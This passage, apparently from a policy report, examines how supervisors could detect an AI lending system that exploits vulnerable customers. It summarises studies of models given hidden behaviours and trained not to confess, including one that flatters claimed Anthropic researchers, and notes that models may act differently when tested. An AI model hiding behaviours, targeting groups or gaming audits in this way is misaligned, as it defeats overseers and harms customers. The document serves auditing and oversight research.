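Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 such models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, and trained them not to confess. Their investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with each one and then guessed up to ten times what was wrong with it. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many text fragments for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent.

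A stronger investigator would probably do better, but the scoring was also generous. A run could count as successful even with nine wrong guesses, and a supervisor would have to check them all.

One of the hidden behaviours resembles targeting. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A chatbot that had learned to press confused borrowers might similarly reveal its targets by producing users who sound confused, though nobody seems to have tried this on a sales system.

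Sheshadri and colleagues also found that evidence was easier to produce than to interpret. Summaries of one model's conversations directly described its rising enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy. An investigator could make a similar mistake with a chatbot that was warm to all users but pushed loans on only some of them.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a hidden preference for Fanta, which it showed when asked about soft drinks but not otherwise. They then trained a tiny add-on to make the original model imitate the altered one. The add-on was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly learned the most consistent one and exaggerated it. An automated auditor found the preference in 33 per cent of sessions with the altered model and 100 per cent of sessions with the imitation. For a hidden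 preference for owls, the rate rose from 37 to 70 per cent. A second auditing program did worse overall, but it also did better with the imitation than with the altered model.

The researchers had told the auditor to look for preferences, but not which preference to look for. The method also requires both the suspect model and the original it was adapted from. A lender that adapted a freely available model could supply both, but a lender that rents a closed model from an AI company could not.

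Talaei and colleagues counted the share of sessions in which the preference was found, and warned against flagging a model because of one session. Doing so would raise the multiple-testing problem again. If a chatbot that exploits no one has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged in each session, 30 independent sessions will produce at least one false alarm 79 per cent of the time.

A third technique requires a guess about what the model does wrong, but not when. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) further trained models on blatant examples of a bad behaviour while letting only a small part of each model change. Models that already had the behaviour picked it up more easily than those that did not.

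One test of this technique used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a freely available model that sometimes produces false reports of having run code. Changing 5 per cent of the trainable part produced 64 per cent of the effect of changing all of it. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the model was not known to have, the figure was zero. In another experiment, the technique separated all five models with hidden behaviours from models without them, which ten ordinary ways of provoking a model had failed to do.

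The technique from Kane and colleagues could suit a conduct supervisor well, because a supervisor can easily guess that a sales chatbot might push unaffordable loans but would struggle to guess which customers would prompt it to do so. However, Kane and colleagues have not compared their technique with others in a realistic audit, and the supervisor would need permission to train a copy of the lender's model.

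Most of these results come from models in which researchers had planted the behaviour, which may be easier to find than behaviour a system learned gradually from sales. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. These tools would work on the hypothetical lender's optimiser only if it were a language model. If it only ranks offers, the supervisor has to rely on logs, holdouts and surveys.

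### What supervisors have tried

The FCA has begun to test AI systems with the firms that use them, through a scheme called AI Live Testing. It planned for two groups of roughly five to ten firms each (FCA, 2025). The second group has eight firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, and started testing in April 2026 (FCA, 2026). Their projects include AI support for investment decisions, credit score advice for consumers, and software that makes payments for people. Advai, a company that specialises in testing AI, provides technical help.

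There is no evidence yet on whether the scheme would catch a system that exploits 2 per cent of customers. The FCA expects to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Firms apply to take part, and a lender that suspected its own optimiser of exploiting customers would be unlikely to volunteer. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026), a collection of good and poor practice, draws partly on the scheme. The consumer group Which? supports the FCA's use of such test environments, but only if the FCA also uses them to look rigorously for gaps in regulation. Which? lists exploitative personalisation among the risks.

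The FCA also commissioned *The Mills Review*, a wider review of AI in retail finance. Mills (2026) recommended that the FCA consider building its own capability to assess AI models, because it may not be able to rely on firms' or suppliers' assessments. Mills also wanted the FCA to monitor complaints, prices and customer outcomes across firms in near real time. Supervisors have mostly relied on periodic reviews, which may not be enough when a model can change between reviews.

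Monitoring many firms together would help most if they used the same model. Suppose 20 lenders with 50,000 customers each had bought the invented optimiser. At the complaint rates above, each lender would receive less than one complaint on average from its 1,000 victims, so none would have reason to investigate. The supervisor would still see 7 to 14 complaints in total, but could notice that they were all about lenders with the same supplier.

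Detecting exploitation quickly is harder, because losses and complaints may take months or years to emerge, while prices and offers can reach a supervisor within days. A system that changes weekly could drop a tactic long before the damage appeared in any outcome measure, however often the supervisor checked it. In October 2026 the FCA said it planned to become an "agentic regulator" that uses AI to analyse firms and intervene sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. To catch the invented lender early, the FCA would have to collect data on offers and buyers' beliefs as well as outcomes.

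### The methods compared

In this table, cooperation includes anything that a firm hands over under a legal order.

| Method | Does it need the firm's cooperation? | Can it detect harm to a small group? | Does it show cause? | Does it work when behaviour changes weekly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mystery shops | No | Rarely, because one case looks ordinary | No | No, fieldwork takes months |
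| Matched tests by people | No | Yes, if the script includes the right trait | Yes, for that trait | Rarely |
| Automated testers | Only to use real customer histories | Yes, for traits they can imitate | Yes, for those traits | Yes, if they run all the time |
| Average outcomes | Yes, for data | No | No | No, losses appear late |
| Outcomes by group | Yes, for data | Yes, if the data include the right trait | Not alone | No, losses appear late |
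| Complaints | No | Only if victims notice | No | No |
| Firm's own A/B tests | Yes | Only if someone splits the results by group | Yes, for the versions tested | Only for the period tested |
| Logs and objective functions | Yes | Yes, if the log includes the system's inputs | Partly; better if it records each customer's chance of an offer | Yes, if the firm saves every version |
| Holdout group | Yes | Yes, if large enough and split by group | Yes, for the system as a whole | Yes, for the total effect |
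| Belief survey | Yes, for contact details | Yes, if enough susceptible people answer | Only with a holdout group | Yes, if repeated often |
| Automated audit of a language model | For most of the stronger tools | Sometimes | It shows what the model does, not what customers lose | Only for the version audited |
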